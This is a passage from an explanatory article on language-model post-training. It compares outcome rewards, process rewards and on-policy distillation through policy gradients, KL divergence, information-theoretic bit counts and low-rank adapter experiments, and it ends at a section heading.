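# Dense teacher signals in post-training: on-policy distillation and process rewards

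## How models are trained after pre-training, and where a reward comes in

Developers build a large language model in stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus, and it picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason. Post-training then makes the model useful for tasks such as following instructions, solving mathematics problems or holding a conversation. Most post-training relies on two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate text that somebody else wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own text, and a score called the reward determines how its parameters change.

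That reward often comes only once per answer, so a model may write ten thousand words of reasoning and get back a single 1 or 0. On-policy distillation and process rewards provide more feedback on the same answer. In on-policy distillation, a second model (the teacher) scores every token that the model in training (the student) has written. A process reward scores each step of the reasoning.

On-policy distillation has quickly become a standard part of post-training. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change. In the recipe of 2022 and 2023, which OpenAI's InstructGPT made standard, developers did supervised fine-tuning, then fitted a reward model, then did reinforcement learning against it. In 2025, DeepSeek's R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning central. By 2026, developers were training many specialist models and merging them into one, using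 a new tool, on-policy distillation from several teachers. According to the blogger nrehiew, in *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*, the final versions of GLM 5 and DeepSeek v4 never go through reinforcement learning and get its benefits from the specialists instead.

### Tokens, rollouts and supervised fine-tuning

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prefix (the prompt plus whatever tokens already follow it), the model computes a raw number $z_i$, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns those numbers into probabilities:

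$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The model generates text by drawing one token from this distribution, appending it to the prefix and repeating. A complete answer sampled this way, including any reasoning before the final result, is called a rollout.

The probability of a whole rollout is the product of its token probabilities, which becomes very small for long rollouts. For example, a thousand tokens at probability 0.9 each give about $10^{-46}$. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A token with probability 1 has log-probability 0, one with probability 0.5 has −0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has −4.6.

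Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters to raise the log-probability of each token in a given text. The adjustment is large for tokens the model had given a low probability and very small for tokens it had already given a high one. The method doesn't account for how much each token matters, so, as nrehiew points out, it raises the probability of a crucial mathematical operator and a stylistic "therefore" alike. The text may come from people or from a stronger model, called the teacher. Training on a teacher's text is off-policy distillation, which can use the teacher's tokens alone or its full probability distribution at each position.

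All of this requires good text for the model to imitate, but no reward. Rewards become useful when checking an answer is easier than writing a good one, as with math problems that have known solutions or code that has tests.

### One reward for a whole answer

In policy-gradient reinforcement learning, the student samples a rollout and a grader assigns an outcome reward, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The update then changes the parameters in the direction

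$$\sum_t A \,\nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid \text{prefix}_t)$$

where $\pi$ is the student, $y_t$ is its token at position $t$, and $A$ is the advantage. *DRACO* (2026), a paper on training agents, describes the advantage as a multiplier on each token's gradient: a positive value makes the token likelier, a negative value makes it rarer, and zero leaves it alone. Supervised fine-tuning fits the same formula, with $A = 1$ everywhere and somebody else's text in place of the student's.

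The simplest choice is to let $A$ equal the reward. Wrong answers then contribute nothing, so training amounts to fine-tuning on the correct ones. This works, but the updates are noisy. Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the student's average reward, reduces the noise without changing the average direction of the update. Older methods trained a second network, the critic, to supply that estimate. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which takes less compute because it doesn't train a critic. It samples a group of answers to the same question (64 in the original experiments) and uses their average reward as the baseline. With rewards of 0 and 1, that average estimates the pass rate, the probability that a rollout on this problem succeeds.

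Take the problem (4 + 3) × 6 − 5, whose answer is 37, and suppose the student samples four rollouts.

| Rollout | What the student wrote | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 + 3 = 7. 7 × 6 = 42. 42 − 5 = 37. | 1 | +0.75 |
| B | 4 + 3 = 7. 7 × 6 = 42. 42 − 5 = 38. | 0 | −0.25 |
| C | 4 + 3 = 7. 7 × 6 = 48. 48 − 5 = 43. | 0 | −0.25 |
| D | 3 × 6 = 18. 4 + 18 = 22. 22 − 5 = 17. | 0 | −0.25 |

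The group average is 0.25, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each wrong one gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. (GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which here changes the advantages to about +1.73 and −0.58 but keeps their signs.) Rollout B goes wrong only in its last subtraction, but the update gives all its tokens an advantage of −0.25, so the correct steps "4 + 3 = 7" and "7 × 6 = 42" get the same penalty as the false "42 − 5 = 38". Working out which tokens deserve credit or blame is called the credit assignment problem, and an outcome reward doesn't solve it within a rollout. *TACO* (2026) describes the same problem in models that use tools, where a correct early call loses probability whenever a later call spoils the answer.

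The correct step "4 + 3 = 7" still gets positive credit overall, because it also opens rollouts A and C, and its three multipliers add up to 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.25 = +0.25. The false subtraction gets only −0.25. Over enough rollouts, the errors in credit average out. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives GRPO from the standard theory and describes a single rollout's return as an unbiased but high-variance estimate of how good a token was. Averaging out the errors can take many rollouts, because real ones can run to thousands of tokens and two of them rarely share more than their opening words. A correct step in unusual wording inside a failed answer therefore has nothing to offset its penalty.

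Larger groups help only partly. Mishra and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics with groups of two, four and eight rollouts. The model learned faster with larger groups, but at every group size its gradients still lay mostly along about two directions in parameter space. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from one model, one dataset and small groups. The student learns nothing from a problem when every rollout in the group succeeds or every one fails, because all the advantages are then zero.

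### Forward and reverse KL

A teacher that scores tokens needs a different kind of measure, one for how far the student's probabilities lie from the teacher's. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions. Write $T(v)$ for the teacher's probability of token $v$ after some prefix and $S(v)$ for the student's:

$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_v T(v)\log\frac{T(v)}{S(v)}$$

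$$\text{reverse KL} = \sum_v S(v)\log\frac{S(v)}{T(v)}$$

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the teacher's and student's distributions agree. Forward KL averages over the teacher's tokens, so it penalises a student that gives low probability to anything the teacher is likely to generate. Reverse KL averages over the student's tokens and penalises generating tokens to which the teacher gives low probability.

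Suppose the teacher gives "so" and "therefore" 49.9 per cent each and a nonsense token 0.2 per cent. One student puts 98 per cent on "so" and 1 per cent on each of the others. Another gives all three equal probability. Forward KL is lower for the second student (0.39 against 1.61) because that student gives substantial probability to both good words. Reverse KL is lower for the first (0.64 against 1.44) because the second produces the nonsense token a third of the time.

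The choice between forward and reverse KL matters most when the student is too small to copy the teacher fully. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *MiniLLM* that forward KL then makes the student spread its probability over everything the teacher might write, including some text the teacher would almost never produce. Reverse KL lets the student concentrate on the outputs the teacher is most likely to produce. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, found that outputs became less diverse as they moved from forward towards reverse KL, and that the best choice depended on the task.

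The supervised fine-tuning loss equals the forward KL from the training text's distribution to the student's, plus a constant. When reverse KL is estimated from samples, the teacher scores only the tokens the student samples. If the student gives a good token almost no probability, the teacher almost never scores it. Fine-tuning doesn't have this problem, which is one reason developers usually fine-tune on examples first.

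### Who writes the text, and how often feedback comes

Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, separates two choices that method names tend to blur: where the training text comes from and where the feedback on it comes from. Training is on-policy when the current student sampled the text, and off-policy otherwise. Song and Zheng (2026) note in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that, strictly, even text from an older version of the same student is off-policy. It remains off-policy if the teacher re-scores it, because only the feedback is new.

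The table below also classifies the main methods by how often the model gets feedback. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines that did much to popularise the method, has a similar table, to which this one adds off-policy distillation and process rewards.

| Method | Who writes the text | How often feedback comes | What the feedback is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Other (a person or another model) | Every token | The token to imitate |
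| Off-policy distillation | Other (usually the teacher) | Every token | The teacher's token or its full distribution |
| Outcome reinforcement learning | Student | Once per rollout | A grade for the final answer |
| Process rewards | Student | Once per step | A score for that step |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Every token | The teacher's log-probability |

A dense signal gives feedback at many points inside a rollout. Thinking Machines compares three training methods to ways of learning chess. Outcome reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won. Off-policy distillation is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. On-policy distillation is closer to having a strong player grade each of your own moves.

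The direction of the KL divergence is also a separate choice. Agarwal and colleagues used forward KL on the student's own text in most of their main comparisons.

Some evidence suggests that the source of the text matters in its own right. Nie deliberately over-trained a small model until its score on grade-school mathematics fell to 42.0 per cent, then used it as the teacher for on-policy training. The student reached 46.6 per cent. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the teacher was already worse than the base model, which had scored 44.8 per cent. The successful runs also had the teacher write short continuations of the student's text. When Nie matched only the next token at each position, the score fell to 4.0 per cent.

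### Compounding error

The main reason to train a student on its own text is that a teacher's text may not show it how to recover from its own errors. Suppose a student trains only on a teacher's worked solutions, and the teacher never writes "7 × 6 = 48". The training text then never shows how to notice that error or continue after it. If the student makes the error, it must continue from a prefix unlike any it trained on, where another error is more likely, and each error takes it further from the training text. Researchers call this compounding error, and they call the underlying mismatch between the training text and the student's own text exposure bias.

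*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) presents the classic bound from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. If a learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in situations the expert visits, it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps when it acts on its own, because one early mistake may lead to mistakes at every later step. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$ and a thousand steps, isolated errors would add up to 0.1 on average, while the bound is 100. In the paper's remedy, the DAgger algorithm, the learner acts, the expert labels the situations the learner reached with what it would have done, and the learner is retrained on those labels. Mistakes then grow only in proportion to $T$, provided the expert can recover from the learner's errors. On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language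 models.

It is unclear how much of this worst case carries over to language models. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives the same quadratic growth for off-policy distillation. But *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that part of the penalty comes from how the older analysis measured error. With the logarithmic loss, which supervised fine-tuning uses, the quadratic term can disappear, and querying the expert on the learner's own situations brings no improvement without further assumptions. This result assumes that the learner can represent the expert exactly, and its most favourable form needs an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation. A small student copying a much larger teacher that samples its tokens probably meets neither condition.

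So the case for drift rests mostly on practical evidence, which suggests that the drift is real. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) reports that students fine-tuned on a teacher's reasoning often produce text that differs from the training text, for instance in length, and reach states that lead to wrong answers. *DistillLens* (2026) describes a way to measure such drift: add up the student's divergence from the teacher on the student's own text, then compute how far the total exceeds what the student's error rate on teacher-written text would predict. Gu and colleagues found lower exposure bias in students trained on-policy than in those trained by standard methods.

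On-policy training with a dense signal therefore seems promising in principle, because the student gets far more feedback, and gets it on text it generated itself. How well it works in practice depends on how much more information a dense signal carries than a single grade, how much compute that information saves, and what else the student learns from a teacher whose preferences shape the feedback on every token.

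## How many bits an outcome, a step score and a token score can carry

Information theory sets an upper limit on how much a student can learn from a grade, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. More generally, observing an event of probability $q$ gives $-\log_2 q$ bits, so an event that happens one time in a thousand gives about 10 bits.

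### A pass or a fail

Suppose the student's pass rate on a problem is $p$. A pass then gives $-\log_2 p$ bits and a fail gives $-\log_2(1-p)$. Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A reward of 0 or 1 can carry at most the binary entropy of the pass rate on average. At a pass rate of 1 per cent, a pass carries 6.6 bits but occurs only once in a hundred rollouts. The other ninety-nine carry about 0.014 bits each, because the student was nearly certain to fail. The average is 0.08 bits per rollout.

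| Pass rate | Bits per graded rollout, at most | Bits per token in a 10,000-token rollout | Bits from seeing the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.000047 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.0000081 | 6.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.0000011 | 10 |

The last column is $-\log_2 p$, the number of bits gained from seeing the right answer when the student gave it probability $p$. This gain rises as problems get harder, while the information in a grade falls towards zero. But someone has to supply the answer, and *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post that works through the proofs, notes that finding a correct one by sampling takes about $1/p$ rollouts. At a pass rate of 0.001, that means a thousand rollouts for 10 bits, or 0.01 bits per rollout, which is close to what a grade carries.

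### From the reward to the update

One update can change billions of parameters, so it may seem odd that it carries so little. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 post by John Schulman and colleagues, explains this with the data-processing inequality, a theorem on which no amount of processing can add information about a message's source. The policy-gradient update for one rollout, $G$, is the advantage $A$ times the gradient of the rollout's log-probability. The student sampled the rollout before anyone graded it, so the gradient contains nothing new about the grader. Only the advantage $A$ does. Write $R$ for the unknown reward function, meaning the rule for which rollouts pass, and $I(G;R)$ for the number of bits that $G$ reveals about $R$. Given the training so far,

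$$I(G;R) \le H(A)$$

Multiplying a very long vector by one number changes every entry, but the only news about the grader is still that one number.

An outcome reward doesn't show the student where or why an answer went wrong because, as *STRIDE* (2026) points out, many different errors get the same reward.

Grading a group of rollouts doesn't give one bit per rollout, either. If a problem has a single right answer and the group contains $M$ different final answers, at most one of them is right. There are therefore $M+1$ possible reward patterns, which carry at most $\log_2(M+1)$ bits, as *sft v rl* shows. The four rollouts in the earlier arithmetic example ended in 37, 38, 43 and 17, so their grades carry at most 2.3 bits in total, and only if all five cases are equally likely. If the answer were equally likely to be any of a thousand numbers, grading four different guesses would give about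 0.05 bits in total on average.

Schulman and colleagues limit their argument to policy-gradient methods, and they point out that an algorithm that also learned to predict its observations might get much more information from each episode. The argument also gives only an upper limit, and a student may learn much less.

### O(1), O(S) and O(N)

A quantity is $O(1)$ if it stays under a fixed ceiling however long the rollout gets, and $O(N)$ if it grows at most in proportion to the number of tokens, $N$. *LoRA Without Regret* says that policy-gradient training provides $O(1)$ bits per episode, against roughly $O(N)$ for supervised learning. In its later post on distillation, Thinking Machines says that on-policy distillation also "teaches" $O(N)$ bits per episode. Process rewards fall in between, since a score on each of $S$ steps can carry $O(S)$ bits.

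The number of possible scores limits how many bits a dense signal can carry. If each of $N$ tokens is marked right or wrong, there are $2^N$ possible sets of marks, so the marks carry at most $N$ bits. They carry the full $N$ bits only if right and wrong are equally likely for each token, whatever the earlier marks were.

Real step scores are rarely independent. For a solution with 50 steps, independent right-or-wrong marks could carry 50 bits. But if the scorer marks every step after the first error as wrong, there are only 51 possible patterns, one for each place the first error could fall and one for no error at all. The ceiling then drops to 5.7 bits, which is still several times what a single grade could carry.

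Token scores in distillation are log-probabilities, not right-or-wrong marks, so each one could in principle carry more than a bit. How much the student learns also depends on what the teacher reveals, who wrote the text and the training objective, none of which the $O(N)$ figure accounts for. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, distinguish a teacher that gives its full next-token distribution from one that gives only the probability of the token in the text. When the teacher wrote the text, both kinds of feedback allow the same best possible rate of learning. Student-written text brings an extra statistical difficulty, and Liu and colleagues prove that common training objectives can fail there if they judge candidate models only on the student's past rollouts.

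The notation caused an argument when *LoRA Without Regret* came out, and *sft v rl* summarises the main replies. Ahmad Beirami argued that a correct example carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits about how to succeed, whatever the length of the text, so comparing $O(1)$ with $O(N)$ isn't fair. Susan Zhang pointed out that the one-bit limit comes from grading only the final answer, and that reinforcement learning with rewards along the way doesn't have that limit. Both seem right, and Zhang's point is why process rewards and token scores look attractive.

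### Ord's and Patel's comparisons with pre-training

Toby Ord uses the same count to compare reinforcement learning with pre-training in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so pre-training can't provide more than that per token. Ord estimates that it provides about 3 bits per token once a model predicts text fairly well. For reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, he assumes more than 10,000 tokens per episode, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For long agent tasks, he assumes a million tokens, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. He concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

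The episode lengths are guesses, because the large developers rarely publish them. Ord also assumes a pass-or-fail reward, which carries at most one bit per episode, and only when the pass rate is one half. Partial credit would raise that maximum (a 32-bit reward could in theory carry 32 bits), though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few. He also warns that a higher maximum doesn't guarantee more learning. He hypothesizes that scarce information limits a model's breadth rather than its depth, so that reinforcement learning produces great skill on the trained tasks and less improvement elsewhere, but the bit count alone can't establish this.

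The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel splits the information gained per unit of compute into samples per unit of compute and bits per sample. For a pass rate $p$, he compares $H(p)$ bits per sample for reinforcement learning with $-\log_2 p$ for supervised learning. Supervised learning gives more bits per sample when the pass rate is below one half, and reinforcement learning gives more when it is above. Patel thinks plotting this against the pass rate on a linear axis is misleading, because scaling laws suggest that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same compute. On a logarithmic axis, reinforcement learning is competitive only in a small region at the end of training.

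His model assumes a one-token answer and a student that starts by guessing at random from the whole vocabulary. Pre-training has usually raised the pass rate well above that level before developers start reinforcement learning, so much of the actual training happens in the thin slice. Even at pass rates above one half, seeing the right answer carries at least as much information on average as a grade, because it also reveals whether any particular guess was right. The curve $-\log_2 p$ dips below $H(p)$ there because it describes only the cases where the student's likely answer was correct, and leaves out the rarer, more surprising ones.

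Patel's point about noise doesn't depend on those assumptions. At a pass rate of 0.001, about 94 per cent of groups of 64 rollouts contain no success. The student gets no update from those groups, then a large update from the occasional group with a success.

### Capacity, news and usefulness

"Bits per episode" can mean at least three things, and the $O(N)$ claim runs them together:

- the capacity of the signal, which is the most it could carry;
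- the news in it, which is what the student couldn't already have predicted;
- the useful part of that news, which is what helps with the task.

Suppose a teacher scores rollout B, which gets "4 + 3 = 7" and "7 × 6 = 42" right and then writes "42 − 5 = 38". Teacher and student both give the 7 a probability near 1, so its score carries almost no information. If the teacher gives "so" a higher probability than "therefore" at the start of a sentence, the score gives the student new information but doesn't change the answer. The low score on 38 is both new and useful. Each of these tokens adds equally to the signal's capacity.

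*SRPO* (2026), a paper on self-distillation, contrasts $O(1)$ with $O(T)$ bits for a rollout of $T$ tokens and says that this increase in density "translates directly" into sample efficiency. The improvement it cites is 10 to 100 times fewer gradient steps. Reasoning rollouts often run to thousands of tokens, so if density translated directly, the improvement should also be in the thousands.

For a teacher that got its skill from reinforcement learning, there is also reason to think that most token scores contain little news. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared models before and after training with three different policy-gradient algorithms and found the same pattern each time: only a small fraction of token positions carry the useful signal. Elsewhere the teacher would mostly confirm what the student was going to write. (Whether a student can do without the scores at those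 positions is an experimental question, which a later section takes up.)

### A teacher made by reinforcement learning

If the $O(N)$ claim is about useful information, it can't be right when the teacher starts as a copy of the student and changes only through outcome reinforcement learning. Such a teacher learns about the grader only through its rewards, which carry at most about one bit per episode. The student has no access to the grader and sees only the teacher's scores. By the data-processing inequality, those scores can't contain more information about the grader than the teacher received.

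DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million episodes, by Thinking Machines' count, so at one bit per episode its rewards carried at most 5.3 million bits. If such a teacher scored every token in a thousand student rollouts of 10,000 tokens each, it would produce ten million scores. If each score held a new bit about the task, the student would end up with nearly twice as much information about the grader as the teacher had.

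The student mostly gains speed from the teacher's token scores. A student that needs 50,000 bits about the grader must see at least 50,000 graded rollouts to get them, at one bit each. Once the teacher has the same 50,000 bits, they might fit into the token scores of a few hundred rollouts.

Thinking Machines ran almost exactly this test. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with outcome rewards, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy caught up in under 10 updates, where reinforcement learning had taken 70. According to the post, reinforcement learning spends most of its compute on search, trying small variations on a strategy and slowly finding which ones help, while distillation only has to learn the final strategy. This explanation fits the bit count well, and it doesn't require the teacher's scores to contain any information about the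 task beyond what was in the rewards used to train the teacher.

In another run, the student trained on 5,120 rollouts of a single mathematics problem, a limit calculation, and roughly matched the teacher on a separate competition test. The scores came from the teacher's token probabilities on that one problem, so they can't have taught the student the answers to other problems and must have conveyed a general way of working.

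In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) train models whose changes have a very short description, because this allows a mathematical guarantee about performance on new problems. They first train a large set of parameters by reinforcement learning, then distil the result on-policy into a tiny set. The small version keeps 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's performance, and its changes compress about 15,000 times further. On mathematics, distilling into the tiny set earned 10 per cent more reward than training it directly by reinforcement learning for the same number of steps, which suggests that finding a solution took more parameters than representing it.

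The ceiling applies only to information about the grader. A larger teacher, or one with different pre-training, may contain a great deal of information that the student lacks, and its token scores can carry that too. Even a teacher that began as a copy of the student has tendencies, acquired by accident during training, that the student lacks and that are unrelated to the task.

### Few bits, but on target

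In July 2026 the researcher Beren Millidge objected that bit counts seem to wrongly favor pre-training over reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can produce large improvements in a few hundred updates, and sometimes in as few as ten, while pre-training achieves almost nothing in ten. He argues that a pass or fail concerns exactly what the developers want, while most of the bits in next-token prediction concern things like wording, which are noise for the task. A few relevant bits may therefore improve performance on the task more than many bits that are mostly irrelevant.

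Patel had already conceded much of this. He wrote that the two kinds of bits aren't comparable, because pre-training teaches what internet text looks like and only indirectly how to do valuable work. Internet text also rarely shows a model how to correct its own mistakes. But he argued that the valuable bits are available over only a small part of the range of pass rates.

That reply seems right but incomplete. At a pass rate of 0.001, it takes about 90 rollouts to get one bit, however relevant that bit is to the task. Millidge agrees that reinforcement learning works only when earlier training has brought the base model close to succeeding. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it first looks, since the bit count explains why reinforcement learning can't start from nothing and Millidge's point explains why it does so well once the model is close.

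One piece of Millidge's evidence is weaker than he suggests. He notes that fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers works less well than policy gradients, even though fine-tuning has a loss on every token. But the model wrote those tokens itself, so the only new information is which answers passed. That is still at most one bit per rollout, which gives no reason to expect a large gain from this method.

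His objection matters more for distillation, where the teacher's style of wording affects the update just as its arithmetic does. In *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford course project, Gernitis trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter student with outcome rewards, process rewards and token scores from a larger teacher. The student started at 0.375 accuracy on competition mathematics and reached 0.52 with outcome rewards but only 0.43 with distillation, even though distillation scored every token. With process rewards, it peaked at 0.48 and then collapsed to zero. The results show that more feedback per rollout needn't mean more progress on the task. They don't settle which method is better, because they cover one small student after 100 updates, and distillation was still improving.

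### Evidence from small adapters

Nobody has measured directly how many bits a language model absorbs in reinforcement learning. The closest thing is a set of experiments on how much of the model has to change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, it learns two thin matrices, $B$ with $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows, and replaces $W$ with

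$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed scale. The rank $r$ sets the size of this adapter, which has $r(d+k)$ trainable numbers where the full matrix has $dk$. If reinforcement learning supplies very few bits, even a tiny adapter should have room for them.

Thinking Machines made that prediction and tested it. At one bit per sample, training on about 10,000 problems with 32 samples each supplies at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters. Rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on two mathematics datasets. In supervised fine-tuning on larger datasets, low-rank adapters kept up at first, then fell behind at a point that depended on their rank. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* now gives the one-bit figure as a reason to use small adapters for reinforcement learning.

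Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much smaller. Their method, TinyLoRA, first breaks each weight matrix into its main directions, $U\Sigma V^\top$, and then learns only how to mix a few fixed random matrices $P_i$ between them:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_i v_i P_i\Big)V^\top$$

The $v_i$ are the only trainable numbers, and all the layers can share them. With 13 such numbers, 26 bytes in total, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on grade-school word problems from 76 to 91 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning, also with 13 trainable numbers, reached 83 per cent.

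Morris and colleagues propose an explanation close to Millidge's. In reinforcement learning, the reward indicates which information matters, and anything unrelated to it averages out over many samples. Fine-tuning has no such signal, so the adapter has to use some of its limited capacity to imitate irrelevant detail.

There are reasons to discount this striking result somewhat. The paper's experiments on harder mathematics use a baseline from other work, in which the same untrained model scores 88.2 per cent on the word problems rather than 76. Part of the 15-point gain may therefore come from something like answer format. Averaged over six benchmarks, training 13 parameters gave about two-thirds of the gain from full training. Llama models generally needed around ten times as many parameters as Qwen models, whose pre-training data may have included similar problems. Morris and colleagues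 suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that the adapter mainly changed the style, for instance by making answers longer.

These results are consistent with the one-bit bound, but they are only a weak test of it. The word-problem run graded about 90,000 rollouts, so the rewards could have carried up to 90,000 bits, while the finished adapter holds 208 bits. Its success shows that a very small change is enough to improve this model on this task. That would still be true if each reward had carried a thousand bits and training had used almost none of them.

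If adapter size did track the capacity of the signal, token scores ought to need bigger adapters than grades. So far they don't. Zhu and colleagues distilled into tiny adapters successfully. In *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026), which combines the two signals, changing the rank from 8 to 128 moved the average reward only between 0.824 and 0.844. Gernitis tested the prediction directly, with five ranks and full fine-tuning for each kind of reward. Rank 1 matched full fine-tuning every time, with accuracies of 0.550 against 0.553 for outcome rewards and 0.427 against 0.420 for distillation. (For process rewards, the match is between peak accuracies, before the collapse.)

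Gernitis's conclusion that this falsifies the capacity hypothesis is probably too strong. With 100 test problems, the accuracies are uncertain by about 0.05. The runs were also short, with 1,600 rollouts of at most 1,536 tokens, or at most about 2.5 million token scores. Gernitis estimates that a rank-1 adapter has up to 0.1 per cent as many parameters as the model and can store two bits in each, for a total of up to 3.4 million bits. So even if every token score had carried a full bit of new information, the smallest adapter might have been able to store it all.

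Small adapters may also work for reasons unrelated to bits. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) observes that the gradient from a single token is already a rank-1 matrix, and takes this as support for the low-rank changes seen in reinforcement learning. This can't fully explain why small adapters work, because supervised fine-tuning builds its updates from the same kind of gradients and does exhaust their capacity. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) found that accuracy under reinforcement learning held roughly steady up to rank 32, declined at 64 and collapsed at 128 and 256. A lack of capacity can't explain why larger adapters did worse, and the paper points to the geometry of the updates. But it used a single random seed, and Thinking Machines trained its distillation teacher at rank 128 on similar problems without trouble, so the collapse may be due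 more to tuning than to rank.

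## On-policy distillation step by step

On-policy distillation scores each token by subtracting the student's log-probability from the teacher's. This difference becomes the token's advantage, and the rest of the training loop is ordinary policy-gradient reinforcement learning. Several choices within the method change what the student learns.

### The algorithm

One round of training has four steps:

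1. The student samples a rollout, and the software records the log-probability the student gave each token.
2. The teacher processes the prompt and the rollout in one forward pass and returns its own log-probability for each of the same tokens.
3. The training code subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's to get each token's advantage.
4. A policy-gradient update uses these advantages to change the student.

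A model needs a thousand forward passes to write a thousand tokens, because each token depends on the ones before it, but it can score an existing text of that length in one pass. The smaller model therefore does all the writing, and the larger one only scores. Thinking Machines points out that because every token gets its own score, training can use a rollout before it reaches an answer.

Write $c_t$ for everything that precedes token $y_t$, and $S$ and $T$ for the student's and teacher's probabilities. Then

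$$A_t = \log T(y_t \mid c_t) - \log S(y_t \mid c_t)$$

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_t A_t \,\log S(y_t \mid c_t)$$

The code must treat $A_t$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. If it minimised $-A_t$ directly, the student would learn nothing from the teacher, even though the average of $-A_t$ over the student's samples is the reverse KL. The teacher's log-probability doesn't depend on the student's parameters, so it disappears on differentiation, leaving only the gradient of $\log S(y_t \mid c_t)$, which averages to zero. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports a less obvious version of this mistake, in which a token-level loss with lower variance but an incorrect gradient did little to reduce the KL when distilling a 70-billion-parameter model into an 8-billion one.

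In pseudocode, the whole loop is short:

```
repeat:
    rollouts = student.sample(prompts)
    s = student log-probabilities, recorded while sampling
    t = teacher.logprobs(prompts, rollouts)   # one forward pass
    advantage = t - s                         # held constant
    advantage = 0 on text the student did not write
    loss = -sum(advantage * student.logprobs(rollouts))
    update the student to reduce the loss
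```

Thinking Machines uses a slightly different loss, which replaces the student's log-probability with the ratio of the token's probability under the current student to its probability when the student sampled it. The two losses have the same gradient while the student is unchanged, and the ratio corrects for small changes between sampling and updating. Such changes can matter because two very similar sources of rollouts can give very different reverse-KL updates, as *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) proves. This is a worst-case result and doesn't mean that training is usually unstable.

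Much reinforcement learning code already penalises the student for moving away from a reference model. Thinking Machines notes that on-policy distillation can be a one-line change to such code, with the teacher in place of the reference model.

### Three tokens

Suppose the prompt asks whether 91 is prime, and the student's answer begins "Yes, wait".

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
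|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| , | 0.95 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| wait | 0.02 | 0.40 | +3.00 |

The update makes the student less likely to start this answer with "Yes" and more likely to write "wait" after "Yes,". It barely changes the comma's probability, because the student and teacher already give it similar probabilities.

The size of the update also depends on the probability the student gave the sampled token. The direct push on that token's logit is $A_t(1 - S(y_t \mid c_t))$, which comes to −0.99 for "Yes" and +2.94 for "wait". The strongest updates therefore tend to come from sampled tokens with low student probability. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured this pattern in Qwen3 models on mathematics, and found that the tokens with the largest gradients also had unusually large gaps between teacher and student.

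A score as high as +3.00 is rare, because the student writes "wait" here only one time in fifty. The average advantage at any position equals minus the reverse KL, so it is never above zero. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that most sampled tokens had negative scores at the start of training, so reinforcement came from a small minority of tokens, some of them filler words.

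### The ice-cube question

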